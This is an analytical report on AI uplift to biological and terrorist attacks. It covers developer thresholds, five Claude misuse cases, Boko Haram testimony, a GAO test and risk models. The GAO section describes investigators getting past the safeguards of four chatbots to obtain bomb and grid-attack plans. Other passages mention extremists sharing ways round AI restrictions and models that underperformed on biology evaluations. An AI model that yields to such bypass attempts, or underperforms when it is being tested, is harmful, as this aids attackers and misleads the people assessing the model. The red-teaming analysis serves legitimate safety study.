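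On the other side, besides the plant-biology exercise, several experts said the model had done work they would normally have taken to a specialist consultant. Mythos 5 also did well on computer-based tests of biological design and prediction. In one, Anthropic compared models with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and Mythos 5 matched the best of them. But these tasks are well defined and have a score to aim at, and Anthropic gives such results less weight because AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests of this kind.

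The decision also depended on how Anthropic had worded the threshold. *CB Threat Models* shows that until May 2026 the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic then dropped those words, and a month later it said that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The model seems to have met the old threshold's requirement for the amount of help.

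The new threshold requires a more capable model, but it also covers weapons on the scale of COVID-19, whereas the old one required a weapon with the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19. A model that could replace the experts needed for a weapon as bad as COVID-19, but no worse, would therefore reach only the new threshold, so the change is more than the clarification that Anthropic called it.

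Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change among the updates to its policy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company accepts in the report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors without meeting the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company now looks only at that one. The worry is justified, because if a model triples the number of expert teams that succeed, the danger grows just as much whether or not the model has replaced anyone.

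The verdict made less practical difference than one might expect, because Anthropic added new protections anyway. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It was especially worried about states that probably have active weapons programmes. Anthropic thought a sophisticated state that tried hard would have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it, though it saw no sign that states were making this a priority. Few terrorist groups could do the same. On terrorism, the June judgement is therefore mainly a warning about what would happen if a model this capable became available without safeguards.

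### What would count as evidence for the higher threshold

Anthropic says it could not test in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work, so its experts could only read them and give an opinion. Experts can miss flaws in a well-written design, and they might doubt an odd-looking one that would work.

Outside the developers' tests, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University, including Samuel King and Brian Hie, reported in September 2025 that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses cannot infect people, and doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

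This is evidence for one part of the higher threshold. AI can produce a complete, working viral genome that does not exist in nature, which people could reasonably have doubted a few years ago. A success rate of about 5% is also quite useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs.

But the work is far from showing that AI could design a pandemic virus. Such a virus would have to get past the human immune system and spread from person to person, and the experiment tested neither ability. The designs were variations on a very small and thoroughly studied virus. The team used specialised models whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, and experienced scientists chose the designs and did the laboratory work. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much a chatbot could help people without such expertise, which is what Anthropic's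 threshold covers.

Better evidence would come from a trial that gave a harmless but difficult design problem to specialists and generalists, some with AI and some without, and then tested their designs in a laboratory. If generalists with AI regularly matched specialists, and generalists without it did not, Anthropic could hardly keep saying that its model replaced nobody. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and would need far more than five or six teams.

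Anthropic could state now, in advance, what result would convince it that a model had reached the higher threshold. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached it but complains that nobody knows what score would have been enough. The scores rise with each model, and each time the company weighs all the evidence and decides that it is not yet sufficient. That may be correct every time, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is judging carefully or raising the threshold as its models improve.

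### Developers as their own examiners

The most obvious objection to all these decisions is that Anthropic and OpenAI were judging their own models. Each company chooses the tests and most of the testers, interprets the results, and then decides whether to sell the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have incentives both to overstate and to understate the danger of their models. A high-risk rating advertises a model's capabilities and supports calls for rules that smaller rivals might find harder to follow. A low-risk rating lets a company release its product sooner and with fewer restrictions. Blocked requests annoy customers, and Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.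 Although this is the company's own claim, it may well be true, since better classifiers make fewer mistakes.

Anthropic also words its claims differently for different audiences. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its best models had demonstrated capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking such weapons. The quotation comes from *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The filing is more direct than the system cards, in which Anthropic, as a precaution, treats its models as having reached the lower threshold. The filing is not new evidence about what the models can do, because companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk when they sell shares.

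Developers can reply that they let outsiders test their models. The Opus 4.5 system card lists biological testing with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A Deloitte panel found Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview, and independent experts graded the plant-biology exercises. Outsiders have also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, though not about biology. METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low, using some unpublished material, and did not think the argument adequately supported its conclusion.

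Biology has had less such scrutiny. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the model probably has not reached the higher threshold. But the reviewers find it "highly concerning" that Anthropic did not ask third parties to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities or to check its conclusion. They add that the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts. They also suspect that one computer-based test understated what the model could do, because they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

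Their complaint is mostly fair. Someone who grades a submission is not checking the company's overall conclusion, because they see only one exercise. The number of experts also matters a great deal when they disagree as much as the three chemists did. Anthropic noticed that versions of Mythos 5 and 5.1 without safeguards sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks. It does not think this changed its conclusions, but the problem is another reason to have somebody else check them.

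The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms that outside contractors used to rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had overlooked these platforms in its February 2026 risk report, and has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

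While Anthropic was treating its models as dangerous enough to need protection, part of that protection was switched off, and the company did not notice for eleven months. It deserves credit for publishing the mistake, which no outsider had found. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of its risk reports, but had not done so by mid-August 2026.

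## Five biology cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

Trials and expert panels measure what people can do with a model when researchers ask them to try, but developers also have records of what customers ask for on their own initiative. Anthropic published some of this evidence on 10 September 2026 in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to dating fraud. The biology section describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support weapons development.

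Anthropic believes no company had published evidence of this kind about its own product before. It withheld the names of the users, their institutions and their countries. The users were working scientists, some with ties to state or military institutes. Anthropic does not link any of them to a terrorist group and says it does "not assert that they intended harm."

### What the scientists wanted from Claude

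All five projects were dual-use research, which can serve medicine or defence and could also serve a weapon.

| Field | Who the user appeared to be | Help sought | What the safeguards did | Anthropic's view of the help given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Virus researchers, with work planned at a military institute | A grant application, later editing | Blocked the application | No estimate |
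| Bird flu | A researcher with a credible institution, outside the US | Study planning, data analysis, editing | Kept the work on the weakest models | Limited, mainly clerical |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | An applicant for a state-linked disease laboratory | A grant application | Did not block it | A full draft in about an hour, but no estimate of uplift |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of molecules and software to improve them | Mostly did not intervene | No estimate |
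| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Computer-based redesign, progress reports | Mostly did not intervene | No estimate |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project was gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The application suggested the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the platform's operator was using Claude again within days. Claude later helped edit documents about the same research, and Anthropic infers from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

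The classifier worked but the research continued, which is unsurprising because virologists at a research institute can write a grant application without a chatbot's help. The operator's quick return suggests that account bans are weak protection against determined people, although the classifiers still apply when they come back.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The plans were at a very early stage, but Anthropic thinks the research group probably had samples of the virus. Because of the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher did all of this work with its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited, and much lower than a more capable model would have given. This is plausible, since Anthropic says the weakest models cannot do expert-level biology. But it based this judgement on reading the conversations,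 and nobody knows how far the researcher would have got without Claude.

In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. The classifiers did not block this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. An hour is very fast, and this is the clearest example among the five cases of Claude doing a scientist's work. But Anthropic does not say how good the application was or how long the applicant would have needed alone.

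Anthropic's safeguards did little to impede the venom and toxin projects, and the company says this was by design. Its classifier is meant to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these two users were trained researchers working on new compounds. The classifier guards against the danger described in Anthropic's lower threshold, but the scientists in these cases look more like the people described in the higher one. They already had training and institutional backing, which a terrorist novice lacks, so the five cases provide very little evidence about how much AI would help such a novice.

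Outside scientists also doubted that Claude had made much difference. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, said he had seen no example that people could not have achieved without AI, but added that AI puts such work within reach of a wider audience. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes both Eloit and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, who thinks current chatbots do not greatly change the threat but specialised biological models could. Eloit's point about a wider audience matters most for terrorism, but it can't be tested with Anthropic's cases because everyone in them was already a scientist.

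None of the five cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos families, so the cases can't establish how much those models would help the same users.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It describes most of them as "ordinary civilian science" and says that some had notable dual-use potential, but not how many. Because the review covered these institutions, it was unlikely to find a terrorist working alone.

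### Why one request can serve a vaccine or a weapon

Weakening a virus for a vaccine requires knowing what makes it harmful, and someone who wanted to keep it harmful would need the same knowledge. Research on the dangerous traits of bird flu could help health authorities recognise a natural strain that might start a pandemic, but it could also help someone create one. Several states pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it, under the name Botox, to treat migraines. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

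A classifier can assess only the text of a conversation, which may be identical whatever the scientist intends to do with the answer. Some people do reveal their intent. According to Wain-Hobson, Google told the BBC that a person had tried to get a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents from its Gemini model. But in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that Anthropic's cases were not like somebody announcing a murderous plan "in a comic book kind of way".

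Anthropic argues that open malice often suggests an unsophisticated user, because a skilled one would hide it behind plausible research. This is probably true, but it means that an innocent-looking request is very weak evidence of innocence and no evidence of guilt, since honest scientists and careful weapons developers would both send one.

Even a scientist's honest account of their work might not reveal whether it serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's purpose. An AI developer sees little of a user's intentions or those of the user's institution, which can differ.

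### Whether secrecy points to a weapons programme

Anthropic's suspicions rested heavily on who the users seemed to be and on their efforts to hide it. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in every case the company suspected users of having ties to the government or military of a country it had banned, of hiding their location and identity, or of both.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and a military institute may have defensive reasons to do so. The US military also funds research on diseases that could affect its troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications,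 the institution's affiliations, the funding source, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

Koblentz accepts that secrecy can indicate such a programme, but says it can also mean that scientists want the best tools for their careers and live in a country where Anthropic does not sell them. An expert in AI and biosecurity, who asked Gounder for anonymity, also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help that their American and European colleagues get.

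Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays on risky virology, takes the opposite view in *Anthropic Park*. He says the only reason to do work like the chikungunya project today is "to threaten or do harm". He is also suspicious because the users hid their identities, which he thinks conscientious researchers would not do. However, he notes that academic groups published comparable research on bird flu more than a decade ago. He thinks that work was dangerous and useless, and he may be right. But if scientists have done such research openly and for ordinary academic reasons, we cannot conclude from the research alone that its purpose is a weapon.

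Some forms of secrecy are also much stronger evidence of a weapons programme than others. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 projects of this kind serves a weapons programme. Anyone who uses Claude in a country where it is unavailable breaks Anthropic's rules, whatever the research is for, so breaking them leaves the estimate at 1%. In the toxin case, the researcher also told Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in progress reports, which nobody needs to do to gain access. If weapons researchers were five times as likely as others to do this, the estimate would rise to 5 ÷ (5 + 99), or about 5%. The researcher might still have had an innocent motive, such as protecting unpublished results.

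A 5% chance that an account belongs to a weapons programme would be a good reason to close the account, but not to tell the public that its owner was making a weapon. Anthropic mostly kept to this distinction. Klein told Volz that military gain-of-function research was concerning but that "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

### How the headlines compare with Anthropic's wording

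Several headlines left out the uncertainty about the purpose of the research. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* and Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* both present that purpose as a known fact. The strongest wording is in the title of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, though the article itself refers more carefully to "dual-use biological work". Anthropic described grant applications, data analysis and computer-based design, and did not claim that anyone had tried to build a weapon. It concluded that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

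Other outlets kept the doubt in their headlines. The headline of Ortutay's Associated Press article, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, referred to misuse that "could have supported biological weapons", and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* included the word "possible". But "blocked" could also mislead readers into thinking that Claude refused to help. In three of the five cases, Claude gave substantial assistance with the research before Anthropic banned the accounts.

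CBS News also made a less obvious mistake when it reported that the cases "provide evidence of capability". Anthropic had written this about its own tests of models. A developer can learn from the cases who wants help and with what, but they are much less useful for measuring a model's capability, because nobody set the tasks or scored the results.

Anthropic shares some of the blame with journalists for the confusion. It introduces the whole publication as an account of "threat actors" who tried to use Claude for "malicious activity", and the biology section is the only place where it declines to claim that the scientists meant harm. Business Standard's otherwise careful summary applied the phrase "malicious activity" to the five cases.

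### Calls for restriction and the problem of verification

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read Anthropic's account before publication. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, a description that goes well beyond what Anthropic established. Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and that only trusted researchers should have access to AI models with these capabilities.

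His proposal does not depend on his description of the five cases. If a developer cannot tell from a conversation whether the user is making a medicine or a weapon, it makes sense to check who the user is first. Anthropic reached the same conclusion from the venom and toxin cases, in which a stricter classifier would also have blocked research on painkillers. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic announced an access programme for advanced biology, developed with the US government, that it expected to open to scientists soon.

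Some academics see a danger in leaving these decisions to companies. Wain-Hobson reports that Kristian Andersen, a virologist, described the work to the journal *Science* as "basic research". Wain-Hobson also quotes a worry from the same coverage that a company can decide a line of research is dangerous and "just shut it down". Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits Anthropic with catching and publishing the attempts, but points out that it did so voluntarily, since no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks.

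The public also has no way to check Anthropic's account. Combs quotes an anonymous X user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. The complaint has some merit. Anthropic published neither the conversations nor the names, and it has a commercial interest in seeming powerful and responsible. Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the CDC, reviewed the text in advance, but that is not the same as examining the evidence behind it.

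Anthropic has a decent reason for its secrecy, since naming scientists who may be innocent could endanger them. It says it shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and the other AI developers affected, who may be able to check parts of the account. Anthropic also disclosed unflattering details, such as the operator's return within days and the long stretches of work that the classifiers did not block. A company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left these out. Their inclusion makes the basic facts more believable, but Anthropic's estimates of how much Claude helped are still its own judgement.

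## What terrorist groups are known to have done with AI

Anthropic linked none of its five biology cases to a terrorist group, so evidence about terrorists comes mainly from former fighters, police investigations, government tests and intelligence chiefs. These sources leave little doubt that some terrorists use chatbots, but nearly all the public evidence concerns guns, bombs, drones and propaganda.

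### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account is a 93-page study of Boko Haram, whose jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria has killed more than 35,000 people in 17 years. The University of Cambridge published the study on 10 July 2026. Antonia Juelich, who has studied the movement for almost a decade, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in 2025 and early 2026. The interviewees came from both of the movement's factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement had ended in 2024.

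Former commanders told Juelich that foreign members of Islamic State introduced ISWAP to AI around 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The visitors reportedly brought laptops and paid subscriptions and taught senior members how to question a chatbot. ISWAP and JAS then each set up units of engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers to answer fighters' questions with AI. A Greek article on the study, Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* ("Just ask Grok"), mentions a JAS unit with 23 members and solar power.

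The interviewees said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They asked how to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, plan attacks and work out why earlier ones had failed. When soldiers dug trenches around their bases to stop motorcycle assaults, fighters asked how to jump across. One former ISWAP member, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, said the group used to send 200 fighters on a raid and might lose 60, but with AI it learned that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

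All of this is conventional warfare. Juelich writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that such cases "have not yet reached the catastrophic threshold" that AI safety experts and the heads of AI companies warn about. She also wants governments to stop treating terrorists' use of AI as hypothetical, and in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* she calls it a "present and growing" threat. These views are compatible, because a group can already be using AI to carry out deadly bombings without being any closer to causing a pandemic.

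### How far to trust the former fighters

In *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (2026), a review of the study, the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times points out that nobody could independently verify many of the study's central claims. The study contains no forensic evidence and no records from the AI companies. Juelich acknowledges that she could not corroborate several claims, and that her interviews, which record what former members believed, cannot establish whether AI measurably improved what Boko Haram could do.

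The interviewees gave about two interviews each on average, so Juelich could check their stories for changes. Members of both factions described AI units, so the accounts are less likely to be one man's boast, though people who served together may repeat the same exaggerations. The best check would be to compare the accounts with captured laptops, subscription payments or the companies' logs.

Some outside evidence makes the general picture more believable, though it doesn't confirm what happened inside Boko Haram. Dnews reports that researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, got into a forum where Islamic State supporters were teaching one another to use AI and get past its restrictions. United Nations officials had also warned the Security Council in February that Islamic State and its affiliates were increasingly using AI.

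Boko Haram therefore probably used chatbots in its operations, but it is much less certain that they helped as much as its former members think. "We believe it knows everything," one of them told Juelich, which sounds more like faith than careful assessment. Another said that trial and error can kill a fighter, whereas AI provides accuracy. He may be right, but the interviews could not include any fighters killed by following a chatbot's bad advice. The foreigners who brought the chatbots may also have brought years of military experience, in which case former members could be crediting AI with improvements that came from the foreigners' training.

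These members had left by the end of 2024, so they were describing models of roughly the generation that OpenAI and RAND tested in their early planning studies. Those studies found little or no benefit for people planning a biological attack. The fighters may have exaggerated, or the models may have been more useful for tactics than for biology. The fighters may also have had worse alternatives. OpenAI's volunteers were biologists and students with good internet access, and the same answer could have helped a bomb-maker in rural Nigeria much more, because he may have had nobody to ask.

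### From better raids to biological weapons

The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, which carries a Financial Times report on biological risk, cites the Boko Haram study as part of "increasing evidence" that groups use AI to assist terrorism. The study has limited relevance to biology, but it undermines any assumption that terrorists are too backward to use AI or that developers' safeguards stop them from using it.

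Researchers disagree more about whether such use leads to new kinds of weapon. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that his work suggested AI was a "force multiplier", more likely to make groups better at what they already do than to produce new weapons. Subrahmanian holds a similar view. Juelich argues in response that small gains can add up to a new capability, as with drones. Former members told her that AI was important in teaching them to turn drones into weapons.

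If the testimony is accurate, the drone example supports her against a strict version of Klein's view. But Boko Haram already had explosives and people who knew how to use them, so it was combining a familiar weapon with a device it could obtain rather than starting a scientific programme. Fighters also find out quickly whether a bomb or a raid has worked, so they can discard bad advice more easily than a novice in a laboratory.

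### The alleged ricin plot in India

In 2025, police in India uncovered an alleged plot involving ricin, a poison found in castor seeds. A suspect reportedly consulted AI tools.

Even if the report is accurate, "consulted" could mean anything from asking what ricin is to getting help with a step that had failed. To show that AI helped, investigators would need the conversations themselves, evidence that the suspect acted on the answers, and some idea of what he could have found with a search engine. People tried to make ricin long before chatbots existed, so a suspect's use of one is not evidence that it made his attempt possible.

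Even if AI had helped a great deal, the case would be weak evidence about pandemic weapons, because a toxin does not spread from person to person and its harm is limited by how much an attacker can make and deliver. The plot is better evidence of intent, since it suggests that some people who want to use a biological poison will ask AI for advice.

### The GAO's test of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published the results of a covert test. That spring, its investigators had posed as ordinary users and asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan attacks. They chose these four chatbots because they were the most widely used. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and the GPT-5 series.

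The GAO's investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each of two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. Neither scenario involved biology. All four chatbots refused at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. The GAO did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

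The GAO judged the plans "largely viable" after its investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), a bomb squad commander looked at the explosive designs and confirmed that they would detonate. But the GAO did not test every instruction, and it assessed only whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. Some answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed a date that did not match the event it was meant to coincide with.

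Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, told Cybernews that the bomb plans contained no hallucinations (invented facts). This is hard to reconcile with the wrong date, because only the bomb plans gave exact dates. He may have meant the technical instructions.

The test also didn't measure uplift. Anthropic asked whether AI had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Cybernews writes that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but the GAO didn't time anyone working without them.

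OpenAI objected that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own. The objection has some merit. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) notes that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. Professional investigators may also be better at assembling such plans than the average malicious person. OpenAI later tested its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the requests that had produced 325 of the responses. It reported that the newer model generally refused more of them, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

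The GAO's most solid finding is that determined users got past the safeguards on all four products and that the companies' monitoring did little to stop them. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the conversations, but the GAO could not tell whether this was for safety or by mistake.

Even this finding may not apply to biology. Anthropic and OpenAI guard dangerous biological information more heavily than most other subjects, so someone who gets a chatbot to help with bombs might still be blocked when asking about a virus. It would also be much harder to judge whether a plan for a biological weapon would work. A bomb squad commander can recognise a working design because people have built many bombs, but nobody has comparable experience of engineered pandemic pathogens.

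Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO investigation, said it showed that the threat from AI to public safety "is no longer theoretical". For conventional attacks, this is a reasonable conclusion from the failed safeguards, especially alongside the Boko Haram interviews. The GAO did not test pandemic risks, so its results do not support using her statement in arguments about pandemics.

### What the head of MI5 said

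Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, discussed AI and biological weapons in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. His wording matters because he can see secret intelligence that academics and journalists cannot. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports his remarks at length.

He said MI5 had found terrorists trying to use AI to scout targets and attack them more effectively, and he described drones that use AI as a new element. He did not say how far the terrorists had succeeded. He introduced the biological threat with the words "Not yet realised", then said he gave most weight to "AI's potential to change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons".

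Answering questions afterwards, McCallum distinguished two dangers. The first was that unsophisticated people might gain capability if safeguards failed. He described the risk that AI would put dangerous knowledge into the wrong hands as "not yet manifest". The second was that AI might generate pathogens nobody had seen before. These dangers correspond roughly to the developers' lower and higher thresholds. He therefore treated AI-assisted biological weapons as a future threat and terrorists' use of AI for other purposes as a present one.

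Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes another line from the speech, "These risks are real", which could easily mislead people on its own. A risk can be real before anybody has acted on it, and McCallum had just explained that this one had not materialised.

In an October 2025 speech, the head of MI5 said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, but he also warned against exaggeration, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Șeful MI5 avertizează*. By 2026 he ranked biological weapons as the gravest form of misuse. He had also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5 to "separate the bluster from the realities".

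McCallum gave no evidence for the new ranking, so outsiders can't tell whether he had seen secret intelligence or had only read the public system cards. But his phrase "not yet realised" is moderately good evidence that British intelligence knew of no terrorist group that had gained substantial help towards such a weapon, though not that no such group existed. If MI5 had known of one, he would have been misleading the public by using the phrase, when he could have avoided the subject.

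### What the public record can miss

Governments keep much of the relevant evidence secret. According to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, attackers and plotters in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria have used AI in some way, but security agencies often do not reveal how. Courts are a better source, because prosecutors increasingly use chat logs as evidence. But trials usually concern people the police caught, and a group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no logs with a developer.

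Information also tends to become public late. Boko Haram reportedly began using AI in 2023, but a detailed account became public only in July 2026. Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to spread anthrax stayed hidden for almost two years. A group that started working with an AI model from 2026 might not appear in the public record for years. Even a biological attack might not be obvious at once, because it can look at first like a natural epidemic, as the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg points out.

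How much we can infer from the lack of known cases depends on how likely a case is to become public. Suppose each case in which AI gave a terrorist group substantial help towards a biological weapon had a 30% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none would be about 3% if there had been ten cases (0.7¹⁰) and about 34% if there had been three, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence against ten but weak evidence against three. If each case had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of ten would be about 35%.

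Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, said in 2025 that the absence of attacks that relied on generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". Nair, who reported the remark for the website LADbible, mentioned only one case known at the time in which a chatbot had discussed an attack with the attacker. But if Juelich's interviewees are right, Boko Haram had by then been using AI in its operations for about two years. The lack of known cases was poor evidence about conventional attacks, and it may be poor evidence about biological weapons too.

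Secrecy is not evidence of hidden cases, and a simpler explanation for the lack of known ones is that few terrorist groups seem to want a pandemic. The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024) explains that intelligence agencies judge a terrorist threat mainly by intent and capability. McCallum thinks many terrorists "would dearly love" a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, but that is very different from wanting a pandemic, which would also kill their own families and supporters. Boko Haram's fighters, for example, live among the people they hope to rule, so an uncontrollable disease would be a strange choice for them. Aum, which wanted the end of the world, is a rare exception.

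If hardly any groups want to cause a pandemic, there would be few or no recorded attempts whether or not AI could help, so the lack of cases does not show that AI models are harmless. People who fear the models still have to show that somebody both wants a pandemic weapon and could make one with AI. The record would be more informative about lesser biological weapons, such as toxins, because more people seem to want them.

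## Estimates of how much AI raises the yearly risk of an attack

Hardly anybody seems to want to start a pandemic, but one could kill millions of people, so a tiny chance of it may matter more than a much larger chance of a poisoning. Risk analysts weigh rarity against scale by multiplying three numbers:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths if it succeeds

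"Expected" here means the average over many imagined years, most of which may have no deaths. AI uplift mainly affects the middle number, the chance of success. The table shows the effect of doubling that chance from 1% to 2% in each of three cases with invented figures.

| Invented case | Attempts per year | Deaths if one succeeds | Expected yearly deaths at 1% | Expected yearly deaths at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
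| Poisoning | 10 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Pandemic, one attempt a century | 0.01 | 2 million | 200 | 400 |
| Pandemic, one attempt a year | 1 | 2 million | 20,000 | 40,000 |

The uplift adds two expected deaths a year in the poisoning case and 20,000 in the last case. The two pandemic cases differ only in how often someone attempts an attack. Even a perfect laboratory measurement of uplift would therefore be little help in estimating the size of the danger.

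### A model of the lone attacker

Righetti (2025) worked through a calculation of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. He did so before the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, on which he also worked, were published.

Righetti considers only a scenario in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, release a virus that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. This leaves out states, anthrax and any group as large as Aum Shinrikyo's weapons team. He chose such attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to raise their chances. He suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with the abilities he describes.

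He splits the three numbers in the basic formula into six: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti then imagines a future AI system that coaches people in the laboratory so well that, in a controlled trial, 10 more science graduates in every 100 produce an influenza virus within three months. The system also helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts finds satisfactory. His main assumptions are as follows.

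| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else he counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus: baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus: with the imagined AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year: baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year: with the imagined AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

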